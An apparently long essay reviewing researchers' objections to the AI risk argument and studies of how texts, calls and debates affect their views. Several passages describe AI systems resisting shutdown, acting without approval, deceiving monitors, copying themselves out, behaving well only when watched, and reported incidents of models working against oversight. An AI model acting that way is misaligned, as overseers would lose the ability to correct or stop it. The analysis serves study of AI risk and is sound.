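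Suppose the AI estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it lets her decide, and she can tell a good plan from a bad one, she will stop the plan if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6. The AI therefore does better by leaving her in control of the switch, even without a rule about shutdown.

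But the AI's incentive to let its owner decide can disappear. Suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −10, and the AI is 95% sure that its plan is good but thinks its owner misjudges one plan in ten. Going ahead is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10, or 9. Letting her decide is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 10, or 8.5. The AI therefore does better by acting without her approval, even though she needs the switch if its confidence is mistaken.

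Designers also have to get the chosen objective into the system. They choose what to reward, but the system may learn to value something else, as the agent that hoarded keys did. So the objection describes well what designers should aim for. It may also be right, since Thorstad's criticism of instrumental convergence implies that an AI with other values may have stronger reasons not to fight for the switch. But it gives little reason to expect designers to manage this without a lot of work, which is a large part of what alignment researchers do.

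### It may not pursue goals at all

One objection is that advanced AI may be like a calculator, which doesn't resist being turned off however good it is at arithmetic. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, and one respondent wrote that current language models are "non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives".

This objection sounds similar to the one about survival drives, but it is much better. The instrumental argument is that if a system chooses its actions for their effects on some goal, it will have a reason to stay on. People who object that nobody will program a survival drive accept that the system will choose its actions this way, but overlook what follows. The objection here is that the system won't choose its actions this way, so more reasoning about how goal-directed agents behave doesn't answer it.

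Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, made a similar argument in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Yudkowsky had worried that a system trained to predict what people prefer might look for ways to make them easier to predict. Pope replied that such systems make predictions without having prediction as a goal. Similarly, people evolved good eyesight but don't organise their lives around seeing as well as possible.

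Proponents need a separate argument that people will build systems that pursue goals, which Carlsmith's first two premises address. A business would rather have an AI that gets a job done than one that only answers questions about it. Another of Field's respondents thought the top misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

This reply has become stronger, since companies now sell language models as agents that plan and carry out long tasks. But a system can carry out a task without doing whatever it takes to finish it. A satnav finds a new route whenever the driver misses a turn, but it doesn't resist being unplugged, because it searches only over roads. An agent that can read messages, change permissions and start other programs has many more options, and some of them affect whether it keeps running. Experiments can help to show how far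 a particular system takes such options into account, but they can't show this for "AI" in general.

### Nothing like this happens today

Some of the interviewees who didn't want to work on alignment said they would first need to see the problem, or instrumental incentives, in current systems. The neuroscientist wanted either a sign that the field was heading for an existential risk in the next few years or "huge evidence of the near advent" of general AI.

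In 2022 this was a fair request, but proponents could only partly meet it. They had plenty of examples of badly chosen objectives, such as the boat that went round in circles, but none of an AI protecting itself from shutdown. Gates admitted that "nothing like this happens in current day AI systems" and thought those systems weren't yet good enough at reasoning.

In 2025 and 2026, models acted against shutdown or oversight in experiments and in some incidents during real use. Researchers disagree about whether these models were pursuing their own goals or just trying too hard to finish their assigned tasks.

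This distinction does not much weaken the instrumental argument. The CEO AI in Gates's story also has no secret ambitions and is just too eager to finish its task. A model that gets around a safeguard for that reason is behaving roughly as the argument predicts, though perhaps out of habit rather than calculation.

The distinction between over-eagerness to finish a task and a lasting goal matters more for how bad things could get. Over-eagerness should end when the task does, and clearer instructions or better training may cure it. A model with a lasting goal would have a reason to behave well while people were watching and wait for a better opportunity. Researchers can help tell the two apart by checking whether the behaviour stops once the instructions make it plain that a shutdown takes priority over the task, or whether the model pursues the same end across unrelated tasks.

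The new evidence weakens the claim that designers won't build systems like this, since the behaviour appeared without anyone asking for it. It is of little use in judging severity. Uuk and colleagues' complaint about artificial test settings still applies to the experiments, though not to incidents in real use. Sceptics can also point out that people noticed what the models were doing, which suggests that oversight works. But every known incident is one that somebody noticed, so these cases can't show how many others went unnoticed.

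### People or other AIs will oversee it

In Field's survey, 35% of respondents agreed with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Many of Gates's interviewees thought that people would supervise an AI, that a second AI would check the first, or that someone could physically stop it.

There is a good case that monitors can be far from perfect and still prevent an AI from escaping control. Suppose the AI would have to take five forbidden steps to escape, and its monitors catch nine out of ten such steps. Catching a single step is enough to alert people, so the AI escapes notice only if the monitors miss all five. If their chance of missing each step doesn't depend on the others, the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

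Gates replied that an AI could outthink and deceive the person watching it. It might foresee an attempt to stop it and copy itself to the internet first. In the example, this means the chances of catching each step may not be independent. If the AI knows of one kind of step that the monitors never notice, and can make all five steps of that kind, it will almost certainly succeed, even if the monitors catch nine out of ten forbidden steps in general. A second AI built from the same model may not help much, since it could have the same blind spots.

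People also have to be willing to use the off switch. Some interviewees thought that if researchers came close to building something dangerous, everyone would see it and stop. Gates doubted that people are good at stopping something with huge amounts of money and power behind it. David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher who was already sympathetic to worries about AI risk, made a similar point in *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022). He said that by the time people realise they no longer control most important decisions, turning the systems off may do so much economic damage that nobody can afford it. An AI wouldn't need to do anything clever to bring this about, since people have found it hard to give up even coal.

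Of the objections in the interviews, oversight is probably the best reason to think the risk is lower than the argument suggests. It only requires people to limit what a misaligned system can do, not to solve alignment. The replies show only that oversight could fail against a sufficiently capable AI, and whether it does depends a lot on how much effort developers put into it. An interviewee who said "there will be oversight" was assuming that somebody else would make that effort.

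### Testing will catch faults

Several interviewees expected AI to be tested before the public uses it, as bridges and aircraft are. Tests find a lot of faults. If a system passes 3,000 varied tests without failing, one can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar cases. A busy system that makes 100,000 decisions a day could still fail nearly 100 times a day. With ordinary software, somebody would notice the failures and fix the fault.

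The problem is with the word "similar", because no test can include the case that matters most, the first time an AI has a real chance to take control. AIs have to reject catastrophic options, but nobody can safely check in advance whether they will. *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats this as the most fundamental problem in controlling what AIs want. A bank manager can leave £10 on the floor to see whether a cashier hands it in, but would learn little from this about what the cashier would do with a chance to take £10 million and escape.

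Developers can make the tests more realistic by giving the AI what looks like a chance to escape. A capable AI may behave well because it realises it's in a test. But if it can't tell tests from real opportunities, it has a reason to behave well in both, so the tests could deter misbehaviour even when they don't reveal it. Developers can also release systems gradually and study how they work internally.

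The reply shows that passing tests doesn't prove a system safe, but it doesn't show that tests are useless. Tests can find most of the faults that matter to today's users. Researchers who raised this objection were usually right about the systems they worked on, but they may have wrongly assumed that a system that can tell it is being tested would be just as easy to check.

### Normal development will solve the problem

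Other interviewees thought alignment problems would go away in the ordinary course of building AI. According to the project, this category covers many different answers, so it's not clear how many people had the same idea in mind.

One argument for the view is that a company can't sell an assistant that ignores its users, so it has to make progress on alignment to make money. Another is that if AI improves gradually, each generation will show developers what to fix before the next. Pope went further and told Liron Shapira, in *AI Alignment Is Solved*, that researchers had probably basically solved alignment already. He had in mind training models to imitate people and training them on people's ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF).

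Gates found the general objection confusing. Developers might keep getting better at alignment, but Gates didn't see why they would get as far as building systems that share human values, given who those developers are and what they are trying to achieve. A company has a strong incentive to fix faults that annoy customers, but less incentive to fix faults that appear much later or make the product look better. For example, human raters may reward a model for sounding right when it is wrong, and more training of the same kind will then make the problem worse.

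*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives one of the more detailed optimistic plans, which is to have AI do the alignment research. Developers would run 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed. In three months the copies would do 25,000 researcher-years of work, which may be far more than people have ever done on alignment. These AIs would only need to be about as capable as people, so the developers wouldn't have to align a superintelligence themselves.

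The plan depends on the first AIs being trustworthy. If they are subtly unreliable, 10,000 copies will produce a great deal of research with subtle errors, and people will have to check it. Still, checking an idea is often easier than coming up with it, and aligning a human-level system may be much easier than aligning a far more capable one.

The objection that normal development will solve alignment is harder to assess than the others because it is a forecast about a whole industry. The success of chatbots that mostly do what users ask supports it, while recent cases of models working against oversight are evidence against it. It also gives researchers little reason to ignore the subject, since normal development would solve alignment only if the people doing it worked on the problem.

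### Humans are misaligned too

Some researchers accept that AI may be misaligned but deny that this is especially bad. They argue that the danger would be limited to something like the danger from a misaligned person. People disagree, break promises and start wars, yet humanity has survived. Societies have also spent thousands of years learning to use laws, elections and competition to live with powerful agents who don't share everyone's values.

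Gates gave three replies:

1. Most people have little power compared with what a very general AI might have.
2. People create AI systems, so they have a chance to align them that they don't have with each other.
3. People share their biology and much of their culture, so their values are probably closer to each other's than to an AI's.

The second reply is a reason to work on alignment, but it doesn't show that the risk is severe. The third may be weaker now than it seemed in 2022, because the leading systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing. But sounding human is weak evidence of having human motives, and these systems could still end up with "a complex tangle of strange, inhuman drives", a worry that *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* sets out to address.

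The first and most important reply is that the methods societies use to restrain people work because nobody is powerful enough to do without everyone else. Even a dictator needs soldiers who obey, and eventually dies. An AI system that could copy itself and do its own work would need much less cooperation.

The comparison with people isn't very reassuring. Duvenaud worried that human institutions could produce a permanent dictatorship like North Korea even without AI, and said "the only thing that saves us is that these governments are incompetent". He also compared humanity to monkeys. Other primates once produced a species slightly smarter than themselves and slightly misaligned with them, and now monkeys have no say in what happens to the jungle. If the analogy holds, even a small difference in values is enough for the weaker group to lose its say when the difference in power is large.

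### Perfect alignment is not needed

Gates asked about AI failing to do "exactly" what its designers intended, so it was reasonable to reply that AI doesn't need to. Companies function even though no employee does exactly what the boss intends.

Whether a small error matters depends on what kind of error it is. In the earlier factory example, the owner values the result at output times safety, so splitting her budget of 10 evenly gives a result worth 25. If the AI cares about both but puts 60% of its weight on output, it spends 6 on output and 4 on safety, and the result is worth 24, which is nearly perfect. With 90% of the weight on output, the result is worth 9. If the AI leaves out safety completely, the result is worth nothing.

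| Weight the AI gives to output | Spending on output | Spending on safety | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The objection holds if designers give some human values slightly the wrong weight, but not if they leave out an important one. People value many things, and designers may not find out which one they forgot until the AI has traded it away.

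One objection is that the factory's owner would look at it after a week and change the instructions. This is why accepting correction matters more than almost anything else. People can improve an AI with mediocre values if it lets them correct it, but an AI that resists correction will keep even slightly wrong values. Proponents sometimes imply that an AI's values must be perfect, and the objection succeeds against that version of the argument. The core case for risk requires only that some errors would be both serious and hard to reverse.

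### Misuse matters more

Seventeen interviewees said they were more worried about people misusing AI than about misaligned AI, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were going on, and Gates thought this influenced some of the answers. The neuroscientist was worried about government surveillance and military targeting, and thought climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was much more likely than AI to make society collapse.

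Field's respondents gave similar answers when asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI. Another thought people should worry less about rogue AI and more about harms that build up slowly, such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons that make wars more likely.

These concerns are serious, but they don't conflict with the core argument for AI risk. Someone can think misuse is three times as likely to cause a catastrophe as misalignment and still think misalignment has a 5% chance of doing so. The two problems also overlap. Duvenaud, who took both seriously, wondered why people in AI safety don't talk more about "runaway governments or social movements", since AI would make it easier for rulers to control everyone else. Solving alignment wouldn't help with that,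 and might make it worse, because it could give a dictator an AI that reliably followed orders.

The objection is harder to answer as a claim about priorities. Gates argued for working on misalignment partly on the grounds that few people did so compared with other AI risks. That is a good reason if an extra researcher can make progress, but several interviewees doubted that they could. They had other skills and interests, or felt they were too far from the research that mattered. A vision researcher who decides to work on surveillance instead may understand the argument for AI risk well, or may never have thought about it. To find out which, an interviewer has to ask what the researcher thinks would happen when someone tries to turn the AI off.

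## Studies that gave researchers something to read

An interviewer can answer a researcher's objections as they come up, but each interview then goes differently. If researchers all read the same text, it is easier to tell what they are reacting to. A study can also give different texts to different people and compare the results. The two studies of researchers below provide a fair amount of evidence on which texts researchers like, but very little on whether reading changes their minds.

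### Which texts researchers liked

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, gave eight introductions to AI safety to about 28 researchers, picked at random from authors at the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. Everyone got all eight in the same order, with three and a half hours scheduled in total. The researchers then rated each one from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

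The selection leaned towards short pieces for machine learning researchers. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argues in a series of blog posts that larger AI systems can differ from smaller ones in kind as well as degree. Stuart Russell's piece contains the statement that AI Impacts shows to conference authors. Sam Bowman, John Schulman and Paul Christiano are also AI researchers. Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy at the time, and Carlsmith's contribution was a talk version of his six-premise argument. Gates contributed the 2022 Stanford talk about the interviews.

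The table lists the pieces from most to least preferred overall, with their place on each question.

| Piece | Place in the reading order | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* (introduction and three posts) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | 6 | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 1 (with Russell) | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
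| Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 7 | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 1 (with Bowman) | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | 5 | 6–7 | Not placed | 4–7 |
| Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 4 | 6–7 | Joint last | 4–7 |
| Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | 3 | 8 | Joint last | 8 |

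The order of the top two means little. When researchers rated how much they liked each piece, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. One reader of the results calculated that a gap at least this large would arise about 29% of the time if researchers in general liked the two equally. That calculation assumes that different people rated each piece. The same people rated both, which usually makes a comparison more precise, but the gap would be statistically significant only if the correlation between the two sets of ratings were above 0.7. Steinhardt's lead over Carlsmith is more likely to be real, because Carlsmith came last or joint last on every question.

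Gates and Burns concluded that researchers prefer technical material that other machine learning researchers have written for them. There were exceptions, since Gates isn't a machine learning researcher and came second, while Christiano is a technical researcher and came sixth. Gates and Burns also pointed out that people in effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, tend to like Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, who ranked lowest.

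Length doesn't explain the low ratings, since Gates's talk was the longest item and Carlsmith's and Cotra's each had half an hour. Tiredness doesn't explain much either, because people reached Gates's talk after two and a half hours and still liked it. But everyone got Carlsmith's talk straight after Steinhardt's posts, which may have made it seem more abstract than it would have on its own and lowered its ratings. Testing this would have required giving half the participants the pieces in a different order.

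Participants may have rated Gates's own work a little too highly, because they knew Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet. Gates doubted this mattered much, since they were willing to criticise everything in their written comments.

#### What they complained about

Participants repeatedly complained about philosophical approaches and any emphasis on existential risk or fear. They often asked to hear from AI researchers, to see empirical evidence, and to be given "realistic" arguments instead of "speculative" ones.

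A writer can address some of these complaints by adding experiments and cutting thought experiments. The complaint about existential risk is harder to address, because any explanation of the core risk case has to mention a catastrophe. A reader who dislikes the subject will probably dislike any honest account of it.

It's also hard to know how much the participants' judgment that an argument was "speculative" depended on who wrote it. They saw the authors' names, and people tend to call a bold claim speculative when it comes from a stranger, even if they would find it deep coming from someone they respect. One commenter suggested putting the names of well-known machine learning researchers on Cotra's essay to see whether its ratings rose. Gates agreed that an author's standing probably matters, but didn't have the money or the access to researchers to test it.

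### Liking a text and being persuaded by it

The main objection to the pilot is that the texts researchers liked most, Steinhardt's posts, also claimed the least. The posts make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment. If researchers like a text because it contains little they might reject, they could have liked an article unrelated to AI risk even more. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, whereas one who watched Gates's talk would at least know that alignment is a field of research and why people worry about it.

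The question about agreement has this problem too. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. She reads a text arguing that large models will surprise their developers, which she already believes. She gives it 6 out of 7, and her views don't change. Then she reads a text arguing that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%. She finds it overstated and gives it 3 out of 7, but raises her own estimate to 4%, so the text she disagreed with changed her beliefs more.

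The objection is a good one, but it can't explain the whole ranking. Gates's talk came second even though it deals with alignment and existential risk throughout. Russell's piece also argues directly for worrying about advanced AI, and readers agreed with it about as much as with Bowman's and Schulman's. So researchers don't reject every text that raises the subject. Gates had the advantage of describing what researchers like them had said in interviews, and could therefore answer their likely objections.

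Gates accepted that the pieces differed in content as well as presentation, and that the write-up should have made more of this. Gates answered the guess about who would carry on as before by saying that nobody had data on what researchers think after reading different kinds of text, and that other guesses were possible. Gates also thought a lot depended on whether researchers need to have existential risk in mind to do useful alignment work, which people in the field still dispute. If they don't, a text that interests them in the odd failures of large models may be enough.

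Starting with milder arguments may also help, because someone who has thought about odd failures for a few months may be readier to consider a stronger argument, or may even think of it themselves. Other commenters worried that this approach selects arguments for their appeal instead of their truth. A sensible test is whether one would object to sceptics doing the same. Introducing a subject through its least controversial part seems fair enough by that standard.

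Another reader complained that the pilot was based on the assumption that the arguments were correct and only their framing needed fixing. After skimming the written answers, this reader thought many participants already knew the basic ideas but didn't believe them. Gates replied that the interviews had covered researchers' reasons for disagreeing. Gates wasn't surprised that researchers had different priorities, because someone with selfish goals may find it rational to work on AI even if the risk is high. That might explain why people who accept the argument keep working on AI, but not why others reject it.

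The question about informativeness is probably the most relevant of the three for measuring familiarity. Cotra's essay ranked near the bottom on agreement, but readers found it about as informative as Russell's and Schulman's, so they seem to have learned something from it even though it didn't convince them.

Several commenters wanted a question about how much each piece had changed the reader's mind. That would have been an improvement, though people aren't always good at judging this, and the answers wouldn't have shown the direction of the change. For example, about half of Gates's interviewees reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but they weren't necessarily more worried. It's better to ask for people's opinions before and after they read something, and to compare them with people who read something else.

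### Field's reading experiment

Field did this as part of the survey that asked experts about technical terms. Respondents rated their agreement with the nine statements about AI risk, read a short passage that the software chose at random, and then rated the statements again. The reading took less than five minutes. There were four passages:

- **Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine*:** an excerpt from the piece that Gates and Burns also used.
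- **Bill Joy, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*:** a well-known warning about technology, which mostly concerns technologies other than AI.
- **Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*:** a vivid and emotional account of the near future.
- **Will Knight, *A New Trick Could Block the Malicious Use of AI*:** an article from *WIRED* that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk, which served as the baseline.

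None of the passages had a statistically significant effect. After reading them, people agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned about those risks, but chance could easily explain changes this small.

Field also asked how "plausible and convincing" people found what they had read. Russell's passage scored highest, but even that had no detectable effect on readers' opinions. Some of them presumably agreed with Russell already. Others perhaps thought he made a good case but saw no reason to change a rating from "neutral" to "agree".

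Respondents could also write down what they found most implausible. One complained that a passage had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another compared its reasoning to Ray Kurzweil's argument that human-level intelligence will arrive once a chip has as many transistors as a brain has neurons. These complaints are much like those Gates and Burns collected.

#### How large an effect the experiment could detect

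Field suggests that people's resistance to such different texts supports the idea that experts have robust worldviews. But the experiment was so small that it would probably have found no significant effect even if the texts had changed quite a few minds.

Only 87 people got past the reading, which is about 22 for each passage. Researchers often want an experiment to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. For two groups of n people each, the smallest effect that meets this standard is roughly

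2.8 × s × √(2/n),

where s is the standard deviation of whatever the experiment compares. The answers to Field's statements had standard deviations of about 1.0 to 1.3 points, so 1.2 is a reasonable figure. With 22 people per group, the result is 2.8 × 1.2 × √(2/22), or about 1.0. If one looked only at the ratings after reading, a passage would have to move the average by a whole point on a five-point scale, for instance from "neutral" to "agree".

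Comparing each person's two ratings is more sensitive, because most people answer similarly both times, so their changes vary less than their opinions. Field doesn't report the correlation between the two sets of ratings. If it was 0.8, the changes would have a standard deviation of 1.2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or 0.76. The smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect would then be about 0.64 points, equivalent to roughly two in three readers moving one step towards concern, beyond any change in the baseline group.

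Few people would expect that from five minutes of reading. If a passage moved one reader in four by one step, which would be impressive for something so short, the experiment would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take about 145 people per group, or 580 for all four passages. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was much larger, so a study of this size is possible, though expensive.

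Other features of the experiment made an effect harder to find. Most respondents already agreed before reading that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many could not agree much more strongly afterwards. Joy's passage is mostly about other technologies, so only about 44 people read a case for worrying about advanced AI. The baseline group read the *WIRED* article, which is about malicious uses of AI and may have made some of them a little more worried too. However, if people who disliked a passage were more likely to abandon the survey, the remaining answers would overstate how well readers received it.

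Based on the survey's familiarity ratings, only about 14 people in each group were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. If reading mainly affects newcomers, the people who already knew the argument would make the average effect smaller.

#### What an hour did

The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied in March 2026 gives some idea of the effect of longer exposure. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35, partly with counterarguments collected in advance, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher range for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, six chose a lower one and 54 kept the same range. The average rose from about 51% to 57%.

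The share of the audience that went up exceeded the share that went down by 26 percentage points. If Field's passages had moved a net 26% of readers by one step, the experiment probably wouldn't have detected it. This comparison is rough, because the scales differ and the event had no comparison group, but it shows that Field's result is compatible with the texts working about as well as an hour with a professional advocate.

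The audience also became more confident in their estimates, by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among people who had heard only a little about the arguments. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. They may be right, but an hour is a short time to become much surer about the future of humanity, and hearing mostly one speaker's case can make people confident whether or not the case is good.

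The 25 students, academics and university staff in the audience did not differ significantly from the rest, but probably few of them were machine learning researchers. A researcher with technical objections might react more like the self-described experts, none of whom became more worried.

### Eight weeks of argument

Five minutes or an hour may not be long enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration in which the Forecasting Research Institute had people argue about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and work out what evidence would change their minds.

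The project had 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in a relevant field. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Few of the 22 seem to have been machine learning researchers of the kind the other studies surveyed, so the results are at best an indirect guide to how such researchers would respond.

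The sceptics started by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and related material. Karnofsky was at Open Philanthropy at the time, which funded the project. Everyone debated on an online forum and had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side every two weeks. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

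Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' estimates hardly changed, and whether they rose or fell depends on the average used. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another raised theirs only to correct a typing error. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their estimates and none raised them. But GPT-4 had just come out, and three of those six gave the reaction of governments and the public as their reason, so the sceptics' arguments can't be credited with much of the change.

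The participants were a special group, so the study doesn't show that arguments fail to change people's minds about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the sceptics from an earlier tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded people for persuasive arguments. Sceptics qualified only if they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in that tournament, which excluded anyone the earlier debate had persuaded. A random sample of conference authors, many of whom have never thought much about the subject, might well change their views more.

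Small changes are also common in this sort of project. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Many of those scholars had run new studies together, while the forecasters mostly had each other's opinions to consider.

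#### Understanding without agreement

The project is better evidence on whether people can know the argument well and still reject it. At the end, the sceptics and the concerned participants each listed the best arguments for both sides. The sceptics' summaries of the case for concern mostly matched those of the concerned participants. Both included the arguments that alignment is hard, that companies have incentives to be careless and that instrumental convergence is likely. One sceptic wrote that they had "followed the instrumental convergence arguments" but thought such hypothetical scenarios deserved a lot of scepticism.

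The sceptics understood the argument much better than someone who has only heard of alignment, and their median estimate was still about one in a thousand. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and some participants thought the other side had misunderstood them. But it's hard to attribute the sceptics' views to ignorance after 80 hours of work.

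The participants disagreed partly about their starting assumptions. The sceptics thought many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned participants thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five such things, each independent and with an even chance of going well. If all five must go wrong to cause a catastrophe, its probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If all five must go right to prevent one, its probability is about 97%. Two people can therefore agree about every step and still reach opposite conclusions, and a text that only explains the steps won't resolve their disagreement.

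They also disagreed about speed. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, not far from the other group's 40%.

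The sceptics said that evidence from real systems could change their minds, which is also what readers in the pilot by Gates and Burns wanted. One of the best questions the two groups found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

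The most informative question for the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would become worried. Learning that alignment researchers had changed their minds would have made no difference to the median sceptic. This may be reasonable, because if people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too. But it suggests that who makes an argument may matter as much as how well they make it, and an experiment that swapped the authors' names on the texts would be well worth funding.

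## Records from outreach calls, courses and fellowships

Some organisations that recruit people into AI safety publish what they learn about newcomers. The most useful figure comes from Arkose, which emailed conference authors and offered them a call. Its staff judged that nearly half of those who accepted had no prior knowledge of AI safety. Courses and fellowships tend to report much better-informed newcomers, largely because people who already know the arguments are more likely to apply.

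### What Arkose's callers knew

Vael Gates founded Arkose after the 2022 interviews to help experienced machine learning professionals start working on AI safety. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held one-to-one calls with 311 of them. They lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of people had only one call. Staff introduced the topic of catastrophic risks from AI, discussed safety research close to the person's own field and suggested funding, jobs or contacts.

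About 180 of the calls came from emails to people with papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. In reply to a question on its fundraising page, Arkose said that 46% of these people had no prior knowledge of AI safety and another 25% had heard vague arguments but were largely unfamiliar with the subject. That leaves fewer than three in ten who knew it reasonably well. People who reached Arkose by other routes, such as referrals from fellowships, generally knew more.

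These figures are staff judgements after a conversation. During a call, staff can soon tell whether someone thinks AI safety means making self-driving cars reliable, which a ticked box on a survey wouldn't show. This may be why Arkose's 46% is so much higher than the share of Gates's interviewees who hadn't heard of "AI safety" (about a quarter), even though Arkose's calls came later.

Arkose hasn't published criteria for these judgements, and because its purpose was to reach newcomers, staff may have put borderline cases in that group. The name of the middle category, "sympathetic", describes an attitude as well as a level of knowledge, so it isn't clear where staff would have put someone who had heard vague arguments and thought them silly, though such people probably didn't book many calls.

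It's hard to say whether the authors who accepted knew more or less than conference authors in general. Only 2.3% of the people Arkose contacted responded, and people who care about AI risk are more likely to answer an email about it. In an earlier funding request, Arkose said it had ranked its contacts by how interested they were likely to be. Both factors would make those who accepted better informed than other authors. But Arkose also aimed its emails at people with little experience of AI safety, and someone who knows the arguments well has less reason to book an introductory call.

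Of the calls for which Arkose had location data, 90% were with people in the United States, the United Kingdom or Europe, so researchers in China are almost absent from its figures. If researchers who studied in China are less familiar with AI safety than those who studied in the United States, as the 2019 survey suggested, the figures may understate how many conference authors are newcomers. They make it plausible that most authors in 2024 and early 2025 knew little about the core case for AI risk, but they aren't enough to estimate the proportion reliably.

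### What "accelerated" means

In Arkose's best-known figure, 78% of the professionals who filled in its feedback form said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% filled in the form, so the share among everyone who had a call could be anywhere from about 41%, if none of the others had the same experience, to 89%, if all of them did. It is probably below 78%, because people who find a call useless are less likely to fill in a form about it.

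Most of the reported effects were small. Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved* reports that 62% of the first 86 respondents expected an acceleration of up to three months, 14% expected three to twelve months, and 3.5% (three people) reported a significant change of direction. People made these predictions just after a friendly conversation. By comparison, only 15% of the people who answered Gates's follow-up had done something new at work. Only 12 people had returned Arkose's own six-month form by the time of the earlier funding request. Five of them had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done.

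The question also doesn't measure what anyone learned. A professor who had known the arguments for years could feel accelerated after hearing about a grant, and a newcomer could learn the whole argument in the call and decide to carry on as before. Asking people before and after the call to explain briefly why an AI might resist being switched off would have shown much more about how familiar they were with the arguments.

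Arkose closed because it ran out of money. It had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and got little feedback. Arkose guessed that funders may have worried that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off the subject. The closure ended one of the few continuing records of what conference authors know before anyone explains AI risk to them.

### Conversations in Tübingen

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes less formal outreach. Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student in machine learning in Tübingen, Germany, had talked about AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, mostly other PhD students. Some conversations were long and others were quick chats. He also gave talks, including one to his own lab, and took a poster to two events for doctoral students.

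Most of the arguments about misalignment were new to the people he met. Many assumed that AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. They found deliberate harm, such as a government using AI for surveillance, much more plausible than unintended harm. Many felt strongly that AI is just a tool and will do what people want. After some discussion, they usually agreed that the unintended harms were less far-fetched than they had sounded.

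Hobbhahn gives no counts, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%. The conversations were also mostly in one city and its networks. But a talk to one's own lab reaches colleagues who would not book a call with Arkose, so part of this group is less self-selected than the people in most programme records.

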